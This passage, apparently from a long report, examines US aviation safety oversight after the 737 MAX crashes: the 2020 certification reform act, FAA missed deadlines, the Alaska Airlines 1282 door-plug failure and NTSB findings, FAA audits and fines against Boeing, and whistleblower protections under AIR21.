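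A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Boeing stood to lose at least $1 million on every Southwest aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, so the penalty alone would not have outweighed the commercial motive. But Boeing could no longer say that it had no duty to give the FAA such a finding, as it did about the MCAS requirements documents.

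Section 106 limits the FAA's power to delegate. The FAA had delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing without checking the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. It may now delegate findings on a critical feature only after reviewing and validating the assumptions about human behaviour on which those findings rely. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. Routine tasks are exempt.

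The severity of a failure often depends on how fast pilots respond, which weakens the limit. A company that overestimates pilots may rate a failure too mildly for the limit to apply. Boeing did this with unwanted activations of MCAS in normal flight, which it rated "major". It rated some other MCAS failures "hazardous", so the limit would probably have covered MCAS anyway, but it might miss another system.

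The act also addressed "disconnected groups" at the FAA that each knew part of what MCAS did. For each application for an airliner's type certificate, the agency must convene a team with expertise in areas such as engineering, human factors and pilot training, and answer its recommendations in writing. The FAA took this to cover only applications for new type certificates, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Aviation Safety Reform* (2024), the record of a November 2021 hearing. On that reading, the requirement would not have applied to the MAX, which received an amended certificate. The FAA planned to use its existing Technical Advisory Board on both new and amended projects. Senator Maria Cantwell, who by then chaired the committee, objected that the same process had failed to catch MCAS.

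### New rules for Boeing's representatives

Boeing previously chose its own authorized representatives under FAA-approved procedures. Since 1 January 2022, companies that design aircraft or engines have needed the FAA's approval for each new authorized representative. The agency has 30 days to decide on each candidate, can withdraw its approval at any time and may not delegate the decision to the company.

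The FAA must also assign its own staff to advise and monitor representatives who make findings at the large manufacturers. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a representative from contacting the agency. Dostert had complained that both Boeing and FAA managers obstructed such contact.

Undue pressure was a concern when Congress wrote the act. In August 2020 the FAA had proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing, partly over pressure on unit members in South Carolina, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cantwell (2020). The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's delegated work, and a supervisor who does so can be personally fined. Interference means either "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, or other duties that conflict with the delegated work.

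The second part of that definition seems to describe the problem reported by Richard Kucera, the General Electric engineer who had to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted for the FAA. But the ban covers only airliner manufacturers, and General Electric makes engines. The FAA has a general duty to minimize interference at other companies, but this provision does not give it the same power to fine their supervisors.

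A representative at an airliner manufacturer must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. This is a poor route for someone who already fears the company, although representatives can now also contact the FAA directly. The definition of interference may miss quieter pressure, such as a disappointing pay rise, which would be hard to call "blatant or egregious".

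### Pilots, company culture and FAA managers

Boeing had left its assumptions about pilots out of the safety assessment it gave the FAA, and had not redone its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. Section 115 required the FAA to write regulations to prevent both omissions. A company seeking an amended certificate would have to assess how each significant change affected the whole aircraft, using "realistic pilot response times". It would also have to update the assessment after further significant changes and give the FAA its data and assumptions. The act did not set a new response time to replace four seconds, which was sensible, since reaction times depend on the fault and what else is happening in the cockpit.

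In its 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing had promised to set up a safety management system. Section 102 required the agency to make such systems compulsory for companies that both design and build aircraft. Each system must include a confidential way for employees to report hazards, and a way for pilots and airlines to tell the manufacturer when its assumptions about how people will use the aircraft turn out to be wrong. The company must send the FAA a summary of the employee reports at least twice a year. Pierson's warning about the Renton factory went to a manager who could simply disagree with it. Under the new rules, the FAA should at least see a summary of a warning like his, if the employee uses the reporting system.

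The act barred FAA managers from receiving bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. It also gave manufacturers and FAA employees who worked on certification the right to appeal a decision, and it required the agency's head of aviation safety to explain the outcome in writing. The engineers who objected to the MAX's rudder cables never got an answer to their technical argument, and this right would have entitled them to one. The FAA Administrator could still have overruled them, however, and no court could have reviewed that decision.

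Congress was more cautious about changing the rules for old designs. Dostert had proposed that type certificates expire after 25 years, which would have prevented Boeing from certifying the MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. In the act, Congress only told the FAA to consider whether a time limit would improve safety.

### Fifty-seven whistleblowers

In December 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee published a report by Roger Wicker's investigators, who had heard from 57 whistleblowers, many of them FAA employees, over 20 months. Although the MAX crashes prompted the investigation, most of the report was about the FAA's oversight of airlines. The whistleblowers described a similar problem there, in which managers sided with the airline when inspectors found violations, and inspectors who persisted risked being investigated or transferred.

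The most detailed example involved Southwest Airlines, which bought 88 used aircraft from abroad between 2013 and 2017. The airline put them into service based on deficient information about their condition. Inspectors repeatedly warned their managers. In October 2019, the head of the FAA's audit office urged Administrator Stephen Dickson to ground the aircraft that nobody had yet inspected. Dickson refused and gave the airline several more months.

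That office was also supposed to investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The investigators found that the office often sent complaints back to the parts of the FAA they were about, partly because it had too few staff. The bill the investigators supported would rename the office, give it power to investigate retaliation and create an ombudsman for whistleblowers.

One MAX whistleblower had informally tested pilot reaction times in a simulator for the previous 737, which did not have MCAS. Three crews faced a runaway stabilizer. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, all well over four seconds, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft. The test can't establish a typical reaction time because it involved only three crews and used a simulator for a different model.

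The FAA disputed the report. The investigators said documents and interviews supported the great majority of what they had heard. But the FAA had left more than half of Wicker's requests for information unanswered or incomplete, and the investigators could interview only nine of the 21 employees they asked for. They acknowledged that they could not tell how far the wider problems had contributed to the MAX's certification.

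### The FAA's 2021 assessment of independence

A few months after the act became law, the FAA's Boeing office examined whether the company's representatives could work independently. The assessment ran from May to July 2021 (World of Aviation) and included interviews with 32 people (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Of these, 35 percent reported problems such as pressure and difficulty being open with the FAA (Fox Business, *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*).

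That is only about 11 people. If the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share among all of Boeing's representatives could have been between a fifth and a half. Even a fifth of the unit would have been nearly 300 people. The result also can't be compared with Boeing's own 2016 survey to see whether things had improved, because the questions were probably different.

Ian Won, the acting head of the FAA's Boeing office, sent the company the results on 19 August. He wrote that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper members of the ODA unit from communicating openly with the FAA", according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. He called for further fact-finding and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 members of the unit. Boeing said it supported the survey, had begun an internal review and had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence.

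Won's office had become more willing to confront Boeing. In May it had refused to let Boeing begin a key stage of certifying another airliner, the 777X, until the company supplied more data and did more testing. Gates and colleagues reported that the office sent another critical letter in November, the day before Dickson testified to the Senate.

### Seven named whistleblowers

The Democratic staff under Cantwell released the Senate committee's second report in December 2021. Its seven whistleblowers agreed to be named. Dostert was an FAA engineer, and G. Michael Collins and Joe Jacobsen were former FAA engineers. Curtis Ewbank, Ed Pierson and Martin Bickeboeller came from Boeing, and Kucera came from General Electric.

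Ewbank said Boeing had taken a "slice and dice" approach to certifying the MAX, and that flaws in its older system for alerting pilots had been "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA. Bickeboeller, a senior engineer still at Boeing, said the company and the FAA had not properly dealt with his warnings about 787 suppliers that broke the rules. Jacobsen, who had examined flight data from the first MAX crash, told the makers of a PBS documentary that he had warned three FAA managers of a design flaw, and that they thought the pilots should have been able to intervene (Taddonio, 2021, *Senate Whistleblower Report*).

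The Senate Commerce Committee concluded from these accounts and earlier audits that the FAA's Boeing office was still short of engineers and that undue pressure continued. Five of the seven whistleblowers had already influenced the act, so their support for its reforms is unsurprising. Kucera's evidence was more useful for judging whether the reforms were needed beyond Boeing, because he described pressure at a different company and came forward after the act had passed.

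In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2021), Cantwell asked Dickson to review each allegation and brief the committee on its recommendations. The FAA replied publicly that it took whistleblowers' allegations seriously and did not tolerate retaliation. Boeing said it encouraged employees to speak up, that many of the concerns were already public, and that it had worked to address them.

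### Missed deadlines

Dickson had told the committee in November 2021 that the act contained more than 100 requirements and that the FAA was delegating less to manufacturers. The agency had hired 14 human-factors specialists, and in April 2021 it had opened a voluntary programme for its employees to report safety concerns. An expert group was reviewing the assumptions behind airliner designs, including those about pilots' reaction times. Boeing and three other companies already had voluntary safety management systems.

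Cantwell replied that some parts of the act had applied from the day it became law. She said the FAA's two-page memo on the limits to delegation restated the act. The agency did not expect to publish guidance on disclosing safety-critical information until 2022. She also said that 53 people in the FAA's Boeing office were not enough to oversee about 1,500 people at the company.

| Requirement | Deadline in the act | What the FAA did |
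|---|---|---|
| Convene the expert panel on Boeing's ODA | January 2021 | Named its members in January 2023 |
| Review whether certification staff have the right expertise | September 2021 | Missed the deadline; senators were still raising the delay in early 2023 |
| Issue rules on safety assessments | December 2022 | Issued a final rule in August 2024 |
| Issue a rule on safety management systems | About January 2023 | Issued a final rule in April 2024 |
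| Finish revising the process for amended certificates | December 2023 | Had not finished by the end of 2024 |

AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform* reports that Billy Nolen, the FAA's acting head, said the agency had met more than 60 percent of the act's requirements by early 2023. That figure gives a briefing to Congress the same weight as a new regulation, and the regulations took longest. Some delay was reasonable, since the FAA must consult the public on new rules and the act required it to coordinate them with other countries. The delay in the workforce review is harder to excuse, because Congress needed the review to decide how much money to give the agency for engineers, and the FAA had given a shortage of engineers as a reason for delegating.

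The FAA also used its existing powers over Boeing. In May 2022 it renewed the company's ODA for three years instead of the five Boeing had wanted, and Won set conditions for Boeing in a letter. After the door-plug failure of January 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee asked for an analysis of whether Boeing had met those conditions. The FAA told the committee by letter that it was still checking the environment in which Boeing's representatives worked.

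In 2024 the U.S. Congress renewed several of the act's provisions in a wider FAA bill. It also added annual training for unit members, which the FAA welcomed.

### The crew-alerting deadline

One deadline in the act affected Boeing more than the FAA. From 27 December 2022, the agency could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize faults. The FAA had let Boeing leave this system off the MAX. According to Dostert, Boeing had requested that exception on the grounds that the pilots' displays and controls had contributed to only three fatal crashes of the previous 737.

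The deadline threatened the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, because Boeing was running late with both. It did not affect the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which the FAA had already certified. In the summer of 2022, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not give it more time.

Boeing's main safety argument was that all versions of the MAX should have the same cockpit. Airlines planned to fly several versions with the same pilots, and a pilot who moved between two alerting systems might respond wrongly to an emergency. This was a real risk, though a common cockpit also saved airlines money on training. The company's supporters added that Congress had never meant the act's alerting requirement to apply to the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The text gives them some support, since the same section lists both aircraft under the heading "Existing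 airplane designs".

Families of the crash victims and the union representing American Airlines pilots opposed an exemption. Both crashes had begun with confusing alarms, and Boeing had known about the deadline for two years. Dostert wrote in 2020 that a cockpit that met the newer standards would have prevented both accidents. That claim is probably too strong, since a better alerting system would not have stopped MCAS.

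Congress removed the deadline for both aircraft in December 2022, in another spending bill. In return, it required every MAX to have an additional, computed measurement of the angle of attack to compare with the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing must include both features on aircraft built more than a year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines have three years from that certification to add them to older aircraft.

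The compromise may have been better for safety than the original deadline, which would have done nothing for the MAX 8s and 9s already carrying passengers. The two improvements deal directly with a false sensor reading. But Congress tied the schedule to the MAX 10's certification, which the FAA had still not granted by the end of 2024, so two years after the compromise the deadline for older aircraft had not started to run. The episode also gave manufacturers reason to expect that Congress would move a safety deadline if enough orders and jobs depended on it.

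### The expert panel on Boeing's safety culture

Section 103 of the act required a panel to conduct an outside review of companies that design and build airliners under an ODA, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel's 24 seats were divided among NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other ODA companies and independent experts, with one for a lawyer. A majority vote allowed the panel to enter Boeing's premises, interview employees and read unredacted records. One of the independent experts, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash.

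A finding needed the support of 10 members, and a recommendation needed 18. Airlines and other ODA companies held eight of the seats, so no recommendation could pass without at least two of their votes. The recommendations are therefore difficult to dismiss as the views of Boeing's critics.

The panel began work in 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, and met employees at six company sites. Its report of February 2024 contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and found no objective evidence that Boeing's commitment to safety matched the company's description of it. Boeing's documented safety management system followed international standards, but many employees did not understand how it worked or their part in it.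 Some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

The panel credited Boeing with reorganizing the management of its representatives, which had reduced the opportunities for interference. It said retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings the company uses to decide whom to lay off first. The act had given the FAA a say in who became a representative, but Boeing still controlled their pay and job security.

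Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do, and that it would review the recommendations. The door-plug failure had made the findings more urgent by the time the panel reported, although it had not set out to investigate particular accidents. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, a senator pressed the FAA to carry out the recommendations. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality, which also had to address the panel's recommendations. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024, according to FAA testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation.

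Later that year, the Inspector General reported that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system was effective, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. By then the system was several years old, and the panel had found that many of the people who were supposed to use it did not understand it.

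## January 2024: the door-plug failure and what inspection missed

On 5 January 2024, the month before the expert panel published its report, a door plug came off a MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet. The plane, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, had left Portland, Oregon, about six minutes earlier. The plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, was beside row 26 and was about 74 centimetres wide and 150 high. Nobody was in the two seats nearest the hole, but the rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy in the row ahead. The pilots landed back in Portland 14 minutes later. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

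Boeing had only delivered the aircraft to the airline on 31 October 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to work in Boeing's Renton factory that September (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

### Four missing bolts

Twelve stops on the fuselage frame prevent a door plug from moving outwards. To open it, a worker takes out the four bolts that keep the plug from sliding up, lifts the plug until it clears the stops and tips it out. Either of the two lower bolts alone would have kept the plug in place, and so would the two upper bolts together.

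Investigators found none of the damage around the bolt holes that bolts would have caused as the plug tore away, so all four bolts were already missing. Faint outlines left by washers showed that the upper bolts had once been there. Lines of dirt near the seal showed that the plug had moved gradually upwards over many flights. The aircraft had flown about 150 times before the plug slipped past the stops.

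Pilots could not reasonably have noticed the plug moving, because even at its furthest the movement widened the visible gap by only about half an inch. A cabin-pressure warning light had come on during three flights in the previous month, but the NTSB found no connection with the plug and thought the likely cause was an intermittent microchip fault.

### Five damaged rivets

Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier in Wichita, Kansas, built the fuselage and delivered it to Renton on 31 August 2023 with the plug bolted in place. The next day, Boeing staff found five damaged rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit's workers at Renton had to repair the rivets, but only Boeing staff could remove finished parts to give the workers access.

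The two companies argued about the rivets for more than two weeks. On 6 September a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced them, but Boeing's quality staff wrote that they were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the contractor had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. Meanwhile the aircraft kept moving down the production line, and by 17 September it had reached the last of ten positions with the rivets still unrepaired. That evening someone warned in Boeing's log of the problem that if the job required taking something off, "a removal needs to [be] written first".

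According to the next morning's log, the door manager said a mechanic was opening the door. The worker who normally opened door plugs, a man with about 25 years' experience, was on leave that day and the next. Nobody on duty in the door team had ever opened one. The team's leader told investigators that the manager had asked him to open the plug, and he had replied that the job needed special tools, which he did not have.

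Somebody opened the door plug anyway, and Spirit replaced the rivets. On 19 September, somebody closed the plug between about 5:10 and 6:39 p.m., when none of the door team was at work. While Boeing employees were texting about putting the cabin interior back, one of them sent a photograph of the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible positions.

None of the Boeing and Spirit staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened the plug or finally closed it. Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days. At a press briefing in June 2024, a Boeing executive said the crew who prepare aircraft to leave the building had closed the plug, but she later agreed at a hearing that the interviews had not established this.

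### The record that nobody made

Boeing required a "removal record" whenever someone disturbed work that its inspectors had already accepted. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required a quality inspector to sign off on the work. No one created a record for this plug, so it was not inspected after it was closed.

On 20 September, after wall panels had covered the plug, a Boeing inspector signed off the job that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that this meant checking that every step of the repair had a signature, not looking at the aircraft.

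Staff missed another chance to find the empty holes. They had left the original inspection of that part of the fuselage open because of the rivets, but had not marked which steps needed repeating. If they had, an inspector would have checked the area again for defects, including open holes.

Nobody knows who opened the plug, so nobody can say whether that person misunderstood the rule or ignored it. The rule was easy to misunderstand. Boeing's instructions on removals were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Training for the door team was informal and focused on routine jobs. Many experienced workers had left during the MAX grounding and the pandemic. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25 or 30 percent in a decade. Boeing never formally assessed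 the risk of building aircraft with so many new workers.

Boeing knew that the removal process was causing trouble. It substantially revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023 and sent staff 12 alerts about them in the last four of those years. Between 2018 and 2023 the process came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing itself had reported. One involved a wing panel that came off in flight. In June 2023 the company began a risk assessment of removals, which it had not finished when the plug came off.

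After the accident, Boeing searched its records for other times workers had opened or removed 737 door plugs during production. It found 62 since 2018, all with removal records. Because the search relied on records, it could not rule out openings that no one had documented.

### The Board's findings and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide "adequate training, guidance, and oversight" for its workers to follow the removal process correctly. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor, since the agency had not ensured that Boeing addressed a recurring problem. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

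The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production. In the year to September 2023, the agency carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations, none of which mentioned the removal instructions. But the FAA knew about the problem, because its staff had handled the 16 compliance cases and accepted each of Boeing's corrections. The inspectors who spoke to investigators did not know how the agency's planning software selected the risks they should look at. The software rated Boeing's three main plants as high risk, but their size and suppliers alone would have earned them that rating. It justified frequent audits but did not help inspectors decide what to audit. The FAA also normally destroyed its enforcement records after five years, and this problem was at least ten years old.

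The Board made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It asked the FAA to change its surveillance, audit planning and records so that inspectors could follow a recurring problem until the company had fixed it, and to keep older files. It asked Boeing to write clearer instructions on removing parts, give workers structured training and check whether its corrections work. The Board also wanted an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The Board could not judge this itself because it had interviewed relatively few workers and a long work stoppage prevented a wider survey.

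The NTSB's most useful recommendation is probably that Boeing fit new aircraft with two extra devices that hold the plug down even if all four bolts are missing, and that the FAA require them on aircraft already flying. Boeing and Spirit have designed the devices, and workers cannot fit the wall panels until both are engaged. The bolts will also hang from cords when removed, so that a missing one is obvious. Unlike another revision of the instructions, these changes do not depend on a tired or inexperienced worker remembering to fill in a form. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start installing the devices in 2026, once the FAA had certified the design.

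### Who certified the aircraft

The FAA had issued every airworthiness certificate for new MAX aircraft itself since November 2019. In August 2023 some of its officials asked their superiors to give that power back to Boeing, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). They cited steady improvement in the quality of Boeing's aircraft, although the Inspector General later found declining quality in the FAA's own data. Their superiors had not approved the request when the plug came off.

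Boeing therefore had no authority to certify the Alaska Airlines aircraft before delivering it in October 2023, and the certificate must have come from the FAA. (This is an inference from the rules in force at the time, not from the signature on the certificate.)

An FAA inspector who examined the finished aircraft would have had little chance of finding the fault. Insulation and wall panels hid the bolt positions. The plug looked like any other section of wall with a window from inside the cabin, and it looked shut from outside. A test flight would probably have revealed nothing either, since the plug stayed in place for about 150 flights. The inspector could have asked Boeing to remove the panels, but doing that everywhere would have meant dismantling much of a finished cabin and risking new mistakes during reassembly.

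A final inspection can catch visible damage, faulty equipment and missing signatures, but it is much less likely to catch a record that nobody created. An inspector could have read that workers had replaced rivets beside the plug, realized that they must have opened it, and asked for the removal record. To do so, the inspector would have needed to know this part of the aircraft well and have a reason to look at those five rivets among all the other repairs.

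### Was this a failure of delegation?

The door-plug failure was not a failure of delegation in the legal sense. The FAA had kept the final decision for itself, and the Boeing mechanics and inspectors who worked on the plug were acting for Boeing. Manufacturers have to inspect their own work whether or not the FAA delegates anything to them. Putting an FAA employee in the quality inspector's place would not have helped either, since without a removal record nobody would have called that employee to look at the plug.

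The comparison with MCAS shows why approving a design and inspecting production can fail in different ways.

| | MCAS | The door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault was | In the approved design, and so in every MAX | In one aircraft that did not match its approved design |
| Who gave the final approval | Boeing, which the FAA had authorized to approve MCAS | The FAA, which issued the airworthiness certificate |
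| When someone could have found it | During several years of design work | For a few hours on 19 September 2023, before the wall panels went on |
| What the FAA did not have | Boeing's ten-second result and details of the 2016 redesign | A removal record, because none existed |

FAA engineers can study one flight-control function in depth and correct any fault they find in every aircraft before any of them carries passengers. But inspectors can't watch every bolt on 30 or more aircraft a month. In production, the agency has to rely on the manufacturer's quality system, and its main job is to check whether that system works. The FAA failed to do this at Renton, even though some of the evidence was in its own files. It had taken back the job of issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates from Boeing in 2019, yet four years later it certified an aircraft with four bolts missing, which suggests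 that taking work away from Boeing was not enough.

The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat. The original design allowed someone to push the plug shut without its bolts and cover it, and in a more demanding design review someone might have asked what would happen if a worker did that. In both kinds of failure, the FAA also depended on what people at Boeing had written down and passed on.

### The grounding, the factory audits and the production limit

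The FAA grounded the MAX 9 on 6 January 2024, the day after the accident, acting faster than it had in March 2019. The order covered 171 aircraft and required airlines to inspect the plugs before flying them again. By the end of the month, airlines had inspected all but four of the aircraft. Every plug they inspected had its four bolts, so leaving the bolts out, as happened at Renton, was rare, even if breaches of the removal process were not.

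The FAA then spent six weeks auditing MAX production at Boeing and Spirit. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley to the FAA's Administrator (Grassley, 2024), Boeing passed 56 product audits, which examined parts of the production process, and failed 33, including the one on the door plug. The auditors counted 97 instances of noncompliance.

At Spirit, the auditors saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and lubricate it with dish soap, details that made headlines. The NTSB found that an engineering drawing allowed the soap, and that a mechanic had departed from the drawing by using petroleum jelly. The auditors' more serious complaint was that the instructions were too vague to show mechanics what to do.

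Before the accident, FAA inspectors had recorded 68 suspected violations at Renton in a whole year. This count and the special audit's may not cover quite the same work, and inspectors were probably stricter after the accident. Still, the FAA had probably been missing a lot, since the factory is unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse. The audit also recorded 23 examples of employees who did not follow a process or were not proficient in their work, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

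The subcommittee also obtained a survey Boeing conducted in May 2024. Only 47 percent of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure. Most of the production staff the Board interviewed said they did not consider the pressure undue, but they were a small group speaking to accident investigators.

The FAA also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. The factory had been producing about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the limit did not force Boeing to cut production much, if at all. It did stop the company from expanding, which Boeing badly wanted to do, and it gave the agency something to withhold until quality improved. (The FAA later lifted the limit.)

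Boeing agreed with the FAA on six measures of production health, including hours of rework and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory. It also stopped moving 737s to the next position on the line with key jobs unfinished, unless staff had first assessed the risk and planned for it. The Alaska Airlines aircraft had gone through the whole line while two companies argued about its rivets. New members of the door team must now watch each task, do it with help and then do it ten times under supervision.

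### The Inspector General's October 2024 audit

The DOT Office of Inspector General had been examining the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production since July 2022, at the request of members of Congress. It concluded in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that those processes were not effective.

KGW reported that the FAA was carrying out more audits than its rules required, but that they were not comprehensive enough to identify the problems. The agency also did not use data to decide where to send its auditors, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reports that the FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories and had not ensured that Boeing resolved the problems with its suppliers.

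These findings closely match the NTSB's, which is some reason to trust both. The two are not fully independent, because the NTSB published its evidence on FAA oversight in August 2024, as the auditors were finishing. But the auditors had started a year and a half before the accident, so the door-plug failure cannot have drawn their attention to Renton.

The auditors also looked at undue pressure in the factories. Boeing had passed 34 allegations of it to the FAA, and the auditors found that the agency had not shown how it would resolve such cases. One of their 16 recommendations was that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before the company could issue airworthiness certificates again. The 2023 request to return that power to Boeing may explain why they thought this necessary. The FAA's target dates for its improvements ranged from September 2025 to March 2028.

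### The $3.1 million penalty

On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to FAA (2025), these included hundreds of quality-system breaches at Renton and at Spirit's Wichita factory, actions related to the door plug, and interference with safety officials' independence. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates. The FAA's final check therefore had some value when its inspectors could find the fault.

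The interference charge concerns delegation most directly. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Faces $3.1 Million in Fines for Safety Violations* (2025) describes a quality inspector who was pressured to sign off an aircraft that did not meet the required standards. AVweb's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* identifies the person as an authorized representative, which fits the charge better. Although the FAA was issuing the certificates, Boeing's representatives apparently still helped approve finished aircraft, and at least one Boeing employee was still willing to pressure them. The 2020 act allowed the FAA to fine supervisors personally, but the penalty it announced was against the company.

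Boeing paid the $3.1 million fine in full in January 2026, but the public did not learn of the payment until 2 September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, according to Air Data News' *Boeing paid just US$3.1 million over hundreds of safety violations* (2026). The fine was the largest the law allowed the agency to impose, and about a quarter of the $12 million Boeing paid in its 2015 settlement. The limit on production was a far stronger penalty because it restricted how many aircraft Boeing could sell.

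## 2024–2026: the later whistleblowers and what became of their reports

The FAA fined Boeing in 2025 partly over pressure on an employee who was acting for the agency. Most of the people who went public about Boeing after January 2024 were mechanics, inspectors and engineers at Boeing or its suppliers who had no such role. If their employers retaliated, they had to rely on a separate law that Congress passed in 2000.

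### What AIR21 protects

That law, section 42121 of Title 49, is usually called AIR21 after the act that created it. It bars an aviation employer from dismissing or penalizing someone for giving the employer or the federal government information about a suspected violation, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. It also protects people who testify or help in a proceeding about such a violation. Employees who deliberately break a safety rule on their own initiative get no protection.

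Congress originally wrote AIR21 for employees of airlines and their contractors. Boeing employees tried to use it anyway, and in one case on the Department of Labor's 2004 docket, a judge ruled for Boeing without a full hearing. The 2020 certification act rewrote the law to name companies that hold design and production certificates, along with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It now clearly covers a fuselage inspector at Spirit AeroSystems or a contract mechanic in a Boeing hangar.

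The information must relate to a violation or alleged violation. An engineer who reports that a design complies with every rule but is still dangerous, as someone at Boeing might have said of MCAS, therefore has a weaker claim. The law also doesn't mention journalists, so a worker who goes only to the press may have no claim.

Workers have 90 days from the punishment to complain to the Department of Labor, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. They need to show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. If OSHA finds for the worker, the employer may have to reinstate the worker immediately, even while it contests the finding before a department judge. The other remedies are back pay, compensation and legal costs. Since 2024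 the FAA has also been able to fine a company that disobeys a final order.

These terms are fairly generous to workers, but cases can take years. AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate, yet John Barnett, who left Boeing in 2017, was still giving evidence in his case in March 2024. The law does not let a worker move a delayed case to an ordinary court.

### How often complaints succeed

OSHA decides whether an employer retaliated, while the FAA decides whether the worker's safety complaint was valid. *The Seattle Times* analysed how the FAA handled these complaints, using the agency's reports to Congress. The FAA found a violation in about 8.5 percent of 728 complaints between 2020 and 2023, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. It dismissed nearly 40 percent before fact-finding.

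These figures don't fully support AVweb's headline. The FAA can dismiss a complaint because it contains too little information or repeats one already under investigation, and nobody knows how many of the dismissed complaints had merit. The FAA disputed parts of the analysis. The low rate could mean that many complaints were weak, or that an understaffed office investigated them badly, as Senate investigators had found in 2020. The rate also doesn't measure how many workers won their retaliation cases.

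A whistleblower's safety allegations can be substantiated even when the retaliation complaint is not upheld. Martin Bickeboeller, one of the seven whistleblowers in the Senate's 2021 report, complained to the FAA in 2014 about an Italian supplier of 787 parts. The FAA substantiated his allegations in 2016, and Boeing agreed to corrective action, HeraldNet reported. By then Boeing managers had taken him off the 787 and lowered his performance scores. He dropped his retaliation complaint the same year, telling the judge he wanted to work with Boeing on the underlying problems.

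### Six whistleblowers

| Whistleblower | Allegation | Channel and evidence | Company's answer | Regulator's finding | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Barnett, Boeing | Metal shavings near 787 wiring, faulty oxygen systems, lost defective parts | Managers, FAA, OSHA, press; sworn testimony | Denied retaliation | FAA confirmed the lost parts in 2017 | Died in March 2024; family's lawsuit settled in 2025 |
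| Joshua Dean, Spirit | Badly drilled holes in a 737 MAX bulkhead | Managers, FAA, Labor Department; testimony in a shareholder lawsuit | Spirit disputed the lawsuit's claims | FAA told him that a confidential safety programme had dealt with the matter | Died in spring 2024 |
| Sam Salehpour, Boeing | Unfilled gaps and excessive force at 787 fuselage joins | Managers, FAA, Senate; production data | Called the claims inaccurate | FAA report unpublished in June 2025 | Still at Boeing in August 2026 |
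| Richard Cuevas, Spirit contractor | Unauthorized changes to holes in a 787 bulkhead | Boeing's ethics office, FAA, OSHA; his own observations | Boeing found no safety concern | FAA later found different defects in the same part | Lost his job in March 2024; no public outcome known |
| Santiago Paredes, Spirit | Fuselages leaving the factory with many defects | Managers, shareholder lawsuit, press; his own observations | Spirit disagreed | No public finding known | Left Spirit in 2022 |
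| Sam Mohawk, Boeing | Lost track of defective 737 parts and hid some from the FAA | OSHA, Senate; his own observations | Boeing said it was reviewing the claims | No public finding known on his claims | No public outcome known |

### Claims that investigators or companies confirmed

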